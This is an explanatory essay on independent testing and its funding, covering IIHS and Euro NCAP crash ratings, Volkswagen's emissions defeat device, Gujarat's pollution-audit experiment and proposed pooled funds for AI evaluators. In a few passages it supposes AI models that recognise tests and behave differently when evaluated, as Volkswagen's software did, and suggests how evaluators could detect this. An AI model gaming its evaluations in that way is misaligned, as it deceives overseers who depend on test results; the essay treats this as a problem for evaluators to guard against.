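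The reinforced cars did protect their drivers better, on the road as well as in the laboratory, so unlike in the Volkswagen case, nobody had deceived anyone. IIHS had even encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models sooner. But a passenger looking up a "good" rating could not have known that it applied only to the driver's seat.

IIHS also ran the older 40% test on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well. IIHS engineer Becky Mueller had expected this. Testers in right-hand-drive countries crash the opposite side of the car in that test, so a manufacturer that sells one design worldwide has to strengthen both sides. By contrast, only IIHS ran the small overlap test at the time. An AI developer that faces a single set of published safety tests has a similar reason to fix only the problems those tests cover, and evaluators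 with different tests would make that less worthwhile.

IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017. When the two sides differ, the car's combined rating is now the lower one.

### Euro NCAP's 2026 rules

Euro NCAP has had the same problem with automatic emergency braking. Its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, said in Smy's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing* that this happens because engineers who "get paid to deliver five stars" will design for five stars. He called this the downside of Euro NCAP.

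Before Euro NCAP changed its rules, its laboratories altered small details of the standard tests. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues report that some high-scoring cars reacted much worse after testers added a parked car or a few traffic cones, or partly hid the pedestrian, all conditions a driver would meet on an ordinary street.

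Euro NCAP's rules that took effect in January 2026 make its tests harder to predict. The test of whether a car stops when the vehicle ahead brakes used to have four versions, all with the same pair of speeds and the same point of impact. It now covers eleven combinations of speeds and seven points of impact. The manufacturer must predict how its car will perform, and Euro NCAP checks the prediction with randomly chosen tests. It also picks a small variation at random, such as a slight change in the other vehicle's speed or path, and the car fails that variation if it does worse than predicted.

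AI evaluators could copy this method. A developer would state how its model should perform across a broad range of requests, and the evaluator would test a random sample that the developer had not seen.

The new rules don't remove the incentive to design for the test. About 80% of the points in the main crash-avoidance tests still come from the standard range of conditions, with 10% for more extreme ones and 10% for the added variations. For rain, fog and low sun, Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturers' own data. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* reports that the first two cars rated under the new rules, the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, both got five stars. Two cars are too few to show whether the rules are demanding enough. From 2029, Euro NCAP plans to have drivers take cars on long journeys to test more of their driver-assistance systems.

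IIHS has mostly dealt with the problem by replacing a test once nearly every car passes it. In 2021 it introduced a side test with a heavier, faster barrier that delivers 82% more energy. The next year it added a second dummy, the size of a small woman, behind the driver in its older frontal test, because protection in the back seat had fallen behind protection in the front.

### Do better ratings mean fewer deaths?

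The strongest American evidence concerns side crashes. Teoh and Lund's *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* divides the number of drivers killed in left-side crashes between 2000 and 2009 by the number involved in them. It includes only models with standard side airbags, so that the comparison does not simply measure the benefit of airbags. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 70% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones.

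Teoh and Lund controlled for the driver's age and sex and for the vehicle's type and weight, which made little difference to the result. They did not control for seat belts, and IIHS researchers later found that people in lower-rated vehicles wear them less often. Some of the 70% may therefore be due to differences in seat belt use.

The benefit in frontal crashes looks smaller. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) used similar controls and found that the risk of death was 12% lower in good-rated vehicles and 11% lower in acceptable-rated vehicles than in poor-rated ones. The federal data don't identify small overlap crashes, so these figures cover all frontal crashes and probably understate the benefit in the crashes that the test imitates. For the older frontal test, *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results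 to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) compared drivers in head-on crashes and estimated 74% lower odds of death in the good-rated vehicle, but the plausible range was 28% to 91%.

IIHS staff wrote all these studies, so European data are a useful check. *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, analysed 202,360 two-car crashes in Sweden and found that the risk of death was 40% (±16 percentage points) lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. Newer cars were also much safer than old ones in these data, so part of the difference may reflect general progress in car safety. British crash data from 1996 to 2008 showed no statistically significant link between Euro NCAP scores and death or severe injury in frontal crashes, but the sample had only 1,259 people in crashes closely resembling the test,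 too few to rule out a substantial benefit.

A good rating also does not make a small car as safe as a large one. In a barrier test, the force of the crash depends on the car's own weight, but on the road the car may hit something much heavier. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high among small cars* reports that the Ford Fiesta, a very small car, had the highest rate among 2017 models, at 141 driver deaths per million registered vehicle years, while seven models had no driver deaths.

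The number of lives the ratings have saved is harder to estimate, because it depends on what manufacturers would have done without them. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) estimates that they saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. It calculates how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated vehicles had stayed at its starting level. For example, if a good rating cuts the risk of death by 40% and the share of good-rated vehicles has risen from 10% to 90%, a year with 1,000 deaths would have had 1,500 at the old share. The test is then credited with saving 500 lives.

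That method credits IIHS with nearly every improvement after a test began, including any that manufacturers would have made anyway. Schumacher and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing only vehicles with certain safety features once federal rules on those features appeared, but they acknowledge that government tests and standards may explain some of the gain. Their figure is best read as a rough upper estimate, although they list reasons why it could be too low. They value the lives saved at $538 billion, about 900 times the $600 million that insurers have contributed. That ratio leaves out what manufacturers and buyers paid for stronger cars.

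The benefits also took years to appear, because old cars stay on the road long after new ones become safer. The passenger-side test had saved an estimated 185 lives by 2024, compared with almost 25,000 for the original frontal test.

IIHS can at least attempt these calculations because the US government records every fatal crash on public roads, and researchers can identify each car's model from those records. No comparable record exists of the harm that AI models cause, so an evaluator that ranks chatbots by safety can't readily check whether the top-ranked one causes less harm than the others.

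### Why manufacturers responded

Star ratings and four-step ratings let a buyer compare two cars in seconds. AI developers also publish many scores, but their system cards often describe different safety tests, so readers can't easily compare models. The Future of Life Institute's grades are easier to compare, but they apply to companies rather than particular models.

Buyers then have to act on the ratings. *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test* (Cicchino, 2012) reports interviews with managers at 206 of Volvo's 314 American dealerships after the Volvo S60's good result in 2012. Of these managers, 49% reported more interest from customers. These were impressions within a few weeks of the announcement, not sales figures. Some manufacturers that had fought Euro NCAP later put its stars in their advertisements, so they evidently thought the ratings mattered.

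Car buyers have a strong reason to care about crash safety because they will ride in the car themselves. Some AI customers also have a reason to care about safety. Parents may want a chatbot that is safe for their children, and a company may avoid a model that could leak its customers' data. But many of the people safeguards protect are not customers, and a customer planning a cyberattack may prefer a model with weak safeguards.

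Car insurers, which lose money when cars are dangerous, have given IIHS steady funding. No equivalent group of insurers bears most of the cost of harm from frontier AI models and jointly funds tests of them. If courts or laws made developers pay for more of that harm, their insurers would have a similar reason to fund tests.

Some ratings also came before regulation. IIHS began rating head restraints in 1995, and in 2010 the federal government adopted requirements for their size and position that matched those of IIHS. Automatic emergency braking spread without a new law at first. IIHS started rating it in 2013 and helped broker a voluntary agreement, and almost every new passenger vehicle now has it. Roof strength is a weaker example, because the government published its stricter standard in the same year that IIHS began testing, and set it well below what a good rating required. A manufacturer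 that expects a test to become law can save money by designing for it early. AI developers have less reason to design for tests early while no law sets a minimum safety score for a frontier model.

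## How a nonprofit's road tests exposed Volkswagen

American law bans the sale of cars whose exhaust exceeds emissions limits, whereas a car with a poor crash-test rating can still be sold. Manufacturers must therefore show that each new model passes an official emissions test. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States that passed only because their software recognised the test. A nonprofit paid for the road tests that led to the discovery, and two government agencies then spent more than a year getting Volkswagen to admit the deception.

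### How the defeat device worked

The pollutants were nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Diesel engines produce more of them than petrol engines, and from the 2007 model year the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the permitted amount by more than 90%. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that the new limit was hard for diesel manufacturers to meet because adjusting an engine to produce less nitrogen oxide tends to increase soot or fuel consumption.

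Volkswagen supervisors decided that the company could not build a diesel car that both met the new limit and sold well in America. From 2006, its engineers instead developed software to cheat the test, according to the statement of facts that Volkswagen and the U.S. Department of Justice later agreed on.

In the official test, a car drives on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software could recognise that schedule. It kept emissions within the limit during a test but made the emission controls much less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Under American law, such software is a defeat device, which means any design feature that weakens the emission controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting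 the engine from damage.

Some of Volkswagen's engineers objected in 2006, but a supervisor told them to continue and not to get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They made the software better at recognising a test by having it also check the steering angle, because nobody turns the steering wheel when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen added this feature to customers' cars through a software update that it described as an improvement.

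Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, put a defeat device in its larger 3.0-litre engines too. These engines clean their exhaust with a urea solution, and by using less of it on the road, Audi could fit a smaller tank and keep more luggage space.

Routine checks missed all of this. Manufacturers ran most of the tests on cars already in use, and the EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. The agency had known about defeat devices for decades, and in 1973 had accused Volkswagen of using them. But American rules required road measurements only for heavy trucks.

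### Three diesel cars on Californian roads

Researchers at the European Commission had found that diesel cars on European roads emitted on average four to seven times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit that studies vehicle emissions, decided to test diesels sold under America's stricter limit, hoping to show European legislators that much cleaner diesels were feasible. It was not looking for fraud. It hired a team at West Virginia University, which proposed work costing about $194,000, with several options, and received $69,387, according to the team's slides, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

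The researchers had planned to work in West Virginia and northern Florida, but moved to southern California to find suitable cars. The move also let them use the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator. A member of the team later said in a presentation that "serendipity played a major role" (Thiruvengadam, 2019).

The team rented a Volkswagen Jetta and a BMW and obtained a Volkswagen Passat from a private owner, so it didn't need the manufacturers' permission. It installed portable instruments that measured the exhaust continuously while the car was moving. In the Jetta, the instruments and their gas bottles weighed about 150 kg. To check the instruments' accuracy, the researchers ran the Passat on CARB's rollers and measured its exhaust with both the portable and the laboratory equipment. The nitrogen oxide readings differed by less than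 a fifth.

The cars then drove up to five routes, from a Los Angeles highway to a mountain road. The route through the centre of Los Angeles was almost the same one that officials had used decades earlier to develop the laboratory test. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, report these average emissions of nitrogen oxides in grams per kilometre, against a limit of 0.043:

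| Test | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory test | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | not tested |
| City, San Francisco | not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

In the laboratory, both Volkswagens emitted about half the limit or less. On the Los Angeles city route, the Jetta emitted 23 times the limit and the Passat 19 times.

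Some of the difference had innocent causes, but they were far too small to explain a twentyfold excess. The instruments and passengers made the Jetta about 9% heavier than in its official test, and its emissions rose whenever the car burned the soot out of its filter. But the road tests began with a warm engine, which should have made emissions lower than in the laboratory test, which includes a cold start.

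The BMW stayed fairly close to the limit on the highway and in the cities. Yacobucci took its results as evidence that the standard was technically achievable, which deprived Volkswagen of the excuse that no car could meet it. But the BMW also emitted almost ten times the limit in the hills, and nobody had accused BMW of cheating, so a high reading on the road did not prove that a car had a defeat device. The Passat's results were ambiguous too. On a trip of almost 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, it averaged six times the limit but met the limit on flat stretches at a steady highway speed.

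The researchers were cautious in their report, dated May 2014. They called the cars A, B and C, suggested technical explanations such as an undersized catalyst, and limited their conclusions to the three vehicles. This gave a manufacturer much less to sue over than Bose had found in one sentence about its loudspeaker. The researchers also weren't hostile to diesel technology. In their 2016 slides, they called themselves "diesel guys" and blamed Volkswagen rather than the diesel engine.

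### Sixteen months of false explanations

Some Volkswagen employees had learned of the results by March 2014. In late April an internal task force told a supervisor what the company might have to pay for each car if regulators discovered the device. Senior staff decided to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate with regulators.

CARB and the EPA could not explain the strange measurements, so CARB ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions. In October 2014 Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and in December the company announced a voluntary recall that was supposed to fix the cars. When CARB tested cars after the recall, their emissions had improved only slightly.

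The regulators also threatened not to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models, which the company could not sell without a certificate. For a meeting with CARB on 19 August 2015, supervisors approved a script that still concealed the device. One employee ignored the script and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers and on the road. On 3 September Volkswagen formally admitted to both agencies that it had installed a defeat device, and on 18 September the EPA made the violation public.

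CARB had already tried withholding approval for the 3.0-litre engines. In January 2015 it refused to approve the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely assured CARB of this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

The agencies caught the second device after they changed their tests. In late September the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices, and CARB told manufacturers that it would use enhanced tests on diesels. CARB added new screening tests to the standard ones and ran them on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg (CARB, 2015). On 2 November the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating with its larger engines as well. Volkswagen denied it that day, but Audi admitted it 17 days later.

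Volkswagen reached a $15 billion civil settlement with US environmental authorities and car owners, according to the Associated Press' *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (2017). In January 2017 it also agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle other civil claims. One felony was obstruction of justice, because about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees had deleted thousands of documents. The plea agreement placed the company under an independent monitor for three years. By March 2017, prosecutors had charged seven employees.

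### Who held Volkswagen to account

Civil society needed regulators to hold Volkswagen to account. The ICCT and the university completed the first two steps of the accountability chain by getting access to the cars and publishing what they found. They could not make Volkswagen explain the results, and the company's first response was to lie. The regulators could demand answers, check the recall and block new models. They could also reject an inadequate remedy, as CARB did in January 2016, according to CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. Even the original study depended on a state laboratory to show that the Volkswagens passed the official test.

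Events in Europe support this view, because similar evidence had much less effect there, where no agency was ready to follow it up. Evidence of high emissions on the road had appeared earlier in Europe, but no European authority uncovered the software, which was reportedly in about 11 million cars worldwide. European rules at the time did not require anyone to test cars again once they were in use.

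Still, the regulators probably would not have found the device so soon on their own. Volkswagen's diesels had passed official checks since the 2009 model year, and both agencies learned of the discrepancy from the university's work. *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* quotes CARB's executive officer, Richard Corey, crediting "dogged detective work in the lab" for the admission. That fairly describes the last sixteen months, but the cars had looked clean only in the laboratory. Thiruvengadam divides the credit more evenly, saying that the ICCT initiated the work, the university investigated, and CARB "carried the torch".

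An AI evaluator would not have the support of a regulator with the same power. Unlike new cars, frontier AI models do not need a certificate before release, so an official who doubted a developer's explanation could not withhold one, although a state could sue.

### Making a test hard to recognise

Volkswagen's software relied on two predictable features of the official test, the schedule of speeds and the motionless steering wheel. Driving on ordinary roads removed both. Carder and colleagues suggest several ways to make official tests less predictable, including "surprise" driving schedules, schedules that change periodically, and a wider range of temperatures and altitudes.

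However, the results of unpredictable tests are harder to compare. The Jetta emitted twice as much on one highway run as on the other, partly because of rush-hour traffic and partly because the car was cleaning its soot filter. A manufacturer could reasonably object to a penalty based on one such trip. Laboratory tests avoid this problem because every car drives the same schedule in the same conditions.

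The study was convincing because it tested the same cars in the laboratory and on the road. Their emission controls worked in the laboratory, so a broken part could not easily explain the road results. Evaluators could make the same comparison with AI models that recognise tests, by giving a model similar tasks in an obvious test and in what looks like ordinary use. A large difference would not prove deception, but it would give evaluators a specific question to put to the developer.

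### European emissions tests after 2015

Europe now tests cars on the road as well as in the laboratory. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to meet a nitrogen oxide limit in real traffic, measured with portable instruments on the car. The rule has applied to all new cars since September 2019. The EU also replaced its old laboratory test with a longer, more demanding one.

A European Commission working group was already preparing road tests when the ICCT (2014) published measurements from 15 diesel cars, almost a year before Volkswagen's admission. The scandal therefore does not deserve all the credit for the tests. Governments also remained lenient towards manufacturers after the scandal. In October 2015, weeks after the admission, EU governments agreed that cars could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, though they later reduced this allowance.

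The ICCT (2015) argued that Volkswagen's illegal software had drawn attention to the wider problem of other manufacturers using legal loopholes to pass tests with cars that polluted far more on the road. Road tests close some of those loopholes, but they do not help if nobody checks cars after approval. EU rules that took effect in September 2020 therefore require national authorities to test cars already on the market. The rules also allow the European Commission to run its own checks, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

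## The Gujarat audit experiment and who should pay AI evaluators

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, so they had less need than Volkswagen to deceive their testers. In 2009 and 2010, four economists and the state's pollution regulator ran a randomised experiment to see whether auditors would report more honestly under a different arrangement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the results.

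### How factories bought their audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visited each factory three times a year, took samples of its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed false reports.

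The prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees (then $800), but factories paid 24,000 on average, and auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry groups then asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following up on them, but lost.

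### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile makers, around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new audit system and left the other 240 in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. They paid the auditor from a central pool raised for the study, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

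In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

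### More honest reports and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously low.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
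| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more violations in the new one, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the improvement.

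About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, reports a 28% fall.

The evidence that factories became cleaner is weaker than the evidence that auditors became more honest. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. But they had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because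 those factories had a record of violations.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

The researchers made all four changes together, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. They had too few factories to test each change separately, and some would probably not have worked alone. An auditor that earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid less than an audit costs will probably skip some measurements.

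The bonuses began a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. When they began, the pollution reported by auditors in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports in the old system barely changed. The bonuses probably made auditors more accurate, but their timing was not randomized, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison.

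The regulator's powers probably explain why factories responded to honest reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten. Readings more than ten times the limit led to a closure warning or disconnection in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit. The dirtiest factories accordingly reduced their pollution most, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

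Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the gains might shrink over time, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with auditors.

Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Factories pay a fixed fee for the audits but cannot choose the auditor. J-PAL gives no figures on whether audits have stayed accurate under this arrangement.

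### Credit ratings before 2008

Having issuers pay for ratings of their own investments did far more damage in finance. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a bond or similar investment is to be repaid, and AAA is the safest grade. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by US Senate investigators, investors originally paid for the ratings, but the agencies began charging the issuers in 1970.

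Before 2008, banks sold securities backed by risky mortgages and needed high ratings to attract buyers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that a bank that could not get an AAA rating from one agency could try another. Senate investigators found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two largest American agencies, knew by 2006 that many high-risk mortgages were failing. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* reports that the agencies still gave investment-grade ratings to securities backed by these mortgages for another six months. From July 2007, they cut most of the AAA ratings to junk. The investigators thought these sudden downgrades did more than perhaps any other event to trigger the financial crisis.

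Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that money influenced the agencies' ratings, though honest mistakes about the housing market may also have played a part. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

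Investor payment did not guarantee good ratings either. Agencies that relied on investors for payment failed to foresee the collapse in bond prices that began in 1929.

AI developers have a similar interest in good results. Dave and colleagues note that investors and other funders use benchmark scores when deciding what to fund. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. A high score can therefore help a developer raise money, much as an AAA rating helped a bank sell securities.

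### Who pays for AI evaluations now

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Developers ran 68% internally. The rest came from a small group of outside evaluators, many of which appeared in several developers' cards. A few foundations, companies and governments provided most of these evaluators' funding, and some evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped test.

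These figures include only what evaluators and funders disclose. A count of evaluations also gives a short automated test the same weight as weeks of expert work, so it doesn't measure how much outsiders contribute. But such concentrated funding is still risky, because several evaluators could run short of money at once if a single foundation changed its priorities.

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the evaluator, and the payment can grow with the amount of work. This creates a conflict of interest, which the evaluator can limit by publishing its terms. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit whose mathematics benchmark OpenAI funded, says on its *support us* page that it charges companies at least as much as industry consultants would, spends any profit on its mission and discloses research sponsorship. Epoch also holds some semiconductor and AI shares in a diversified portfolio,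 so it has a financial interest in the industry even without a contract.

Philanthropy lets an evaluator turn down such payments, as METR does. The foundation Open Philanthropy says it funded benchmarks that the British and American state institutes used to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But donations can be erratic. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the revenue of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety methods, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood still spent $2.9 million that year by drawing on its assets. A large grant can cover several years, so the drop does not prove that donors had stopped supporting it, but an evaluator with such uneven income would struggle to offer staff permanent jobs.

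Free access to models lowers the cost of testing but doesn't cover salaries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects, all of which relied on temporary resources such as research grants and free credits from model providers. None had all three of its own computing power, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's AI safety institute had a team and a mandate, but there was no public record of it having dedicated computing power. Temporary funding can pay for a good study of one model, but not for keeping the team on to test the next version.

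State funding could provide that continuity. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund AI evaluation as a public good, with laws to protect evaluation institutes from the companies they test. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems for high-risk industries. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could seriously harm outsiders or where auditors needed sensitive information. For AI, the researchers recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, while private firms do the more routine work under public supervision. The study did not measure which systems worked best.

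They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff, and suggest paying for outside audits with a mix of taxes and industry fees. A state institute doesn't need a developer's business, but a new government can cut the institute's budget or change its priorities. Kalkar and colleagues add that caps on public salaries could make it harder to recruit experts.

### Two designs for a pooled fund

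A pooled fund lets developers pay for evaluations without choosing who does them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a voluntary version in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could bring the first members together and supply the initial money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, select and pay the evaluators, and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long. Its independence could also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money.

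Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory fund to pay independent verification organisations, which are bodies licensed or designated under a law to assess AI systems. A public or nonprofit oversight body would decide which organisations qualified. A separately governed fund administrator inside that body would collect fees from developers, assign the evaluators and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators could help govern the fund. Koivula and Tlaie are less strict, because their nonprofit would take advice from both industry and civil society, and they do not explicitly bar companies from its board.

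Under the compulsory plan, evaluators would bid for work by explaining how they would test the system. A committee of independent members would first reject bidders without the necessary skills or security, then compare the prices of the rest. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with no extra pay for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

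The main model for the compulsory fee is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. The board oversees and can fine the firms that audit public companies. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay for the board's work, and those that refuse face legal action. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, oversees the board's funding.

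The board is a good precedent for collecting money from a whole industry, but not for assigning auditors. Its fees pay for supervision, and companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law did not require it. Drug regulation is a closer precedent, because pharmaceutical companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products since 1992 and cannot hire a more lenient reviewer.

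### An example with invented fees

Suppose three developers spend $40 billion, $20 billion and $4 billion a year on general-purpose AI. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate, they would pay the fund $20 million, $10 million and $2 million. Of the $32 million total, the fund would set aside $20 million for evaluations, $5 million for retests and emergencies, $4 million for training and better methods, and $3 million for administration and public reports.

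The smallest developer now wants to release a model that needs a $3 million evaluation. Three evaluators are qualified, but one has to withdraw because its director owns shares in the developer. The fund draws lots between the other two. The chosen evaluator finds that the model's safeguards against cyberattacks often fail, and it receives the same $3 million it would have received for a favourable report. When the developer announces a fix, the fund spends $300,000 on a retest, which the developer cannot block.

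If the developer had hired the evaluator directly, the evaluator could have lost its next contract by writing a harsh report. Losing that contract would cut an evaluator's $10 million annual income by 30%. The pooled fund removes this threat because the developer has no contract to withdraw.

The method of setting fees also affects how much each developer pays. In this example, the smallest developer pays $2 million for an evaluation worth $3 million, so its larger competitors subsidise it. Kalkar and colleagues would take expected workload into account. If the smallest developer accounted for half of all the testing, a fee based only on workload would cost it $16 million. They also propose a sliding scale, which could reduce that fee.

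### Objections to a pooled fund

Developers could still try to control a fund they pay for by lobbying for low fees or sympathetic managers. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a publicly accountable body approve the fund's fees and budget, and that independent auditors check its accounts every year. These rules would make it harder for developers to apply financial pressure, but would do less about the opinions that evaluators and developers share. Many evaluators have worked with developers' staff, belong to the same social circles and hold similar views about which risks matter.

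The committee that assigns evaluators could also favour lenient ones. Gujarat's software prevents this by assigning auditors at random. AI evaluators have more varied skills than those auditors, so a lottery among all of them would sometimes send a biology specialist to test a model's hacking abilities. A lottery among those qualified for each job would avoid most such mismatches and still give the committee little opportunity to favour lenient evaluators.

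A shortage of evaluators is a harder problem. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the two systems, and more firms wanted to join the new one than the researchers needed. By contrast, there are few qualified AI evaluators. If only two can test a particular risk, random assignment changes little, and rotation soon brings the same evaluator back. Kalkar and colleagues would use part of the fund to train new evaluators and would let specialists form joint teams. Both measures should help, but training experts takes years.

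Paying for accuracy would also be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could sample the same chimney with the same method. A second AI evaluator can repeat a test on the same version of a model, but for many risks there is no agreed method for showing which evaluator was right. A bonus for accuracy might work for narrow technical tests. For broader judgments, Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body review a sample of each evaluator's work.

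A compulsory fund also needs a law, and even California's new licensing law does not require developers to get an evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie's voluntary fund could start sooner, but its members could leave after a bad report. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about posts, is partly protected from this problem. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back when the board rules against it. But the board still needs further payments from Meta to continue. A voluntary AI fund could ask for several years' money in advance, which would protect evaluators only for that period.

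Neither kind of fund could punish a developer that ignored a finding. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose sending the full report to the oversight body and, if the developer needed to correct something, to a regulator or court. An AI regulator would need a penalty that developers feared as much as Gujarat's factories feared losing their electricity.

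## METR's assessments of frontier AI companies

METR, an American nonprofit, takes no money from the AI companies it assesses, so unlike Gujarat's auditors, it has no client to please. But it cannot study a developer's unreleased models or internal records unless the developer invites it to. Since 2023 the leading developers have given METR steadily deeper access but kept considerable control over what it may publish.

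### Donors, free tokens and conflicts of interest

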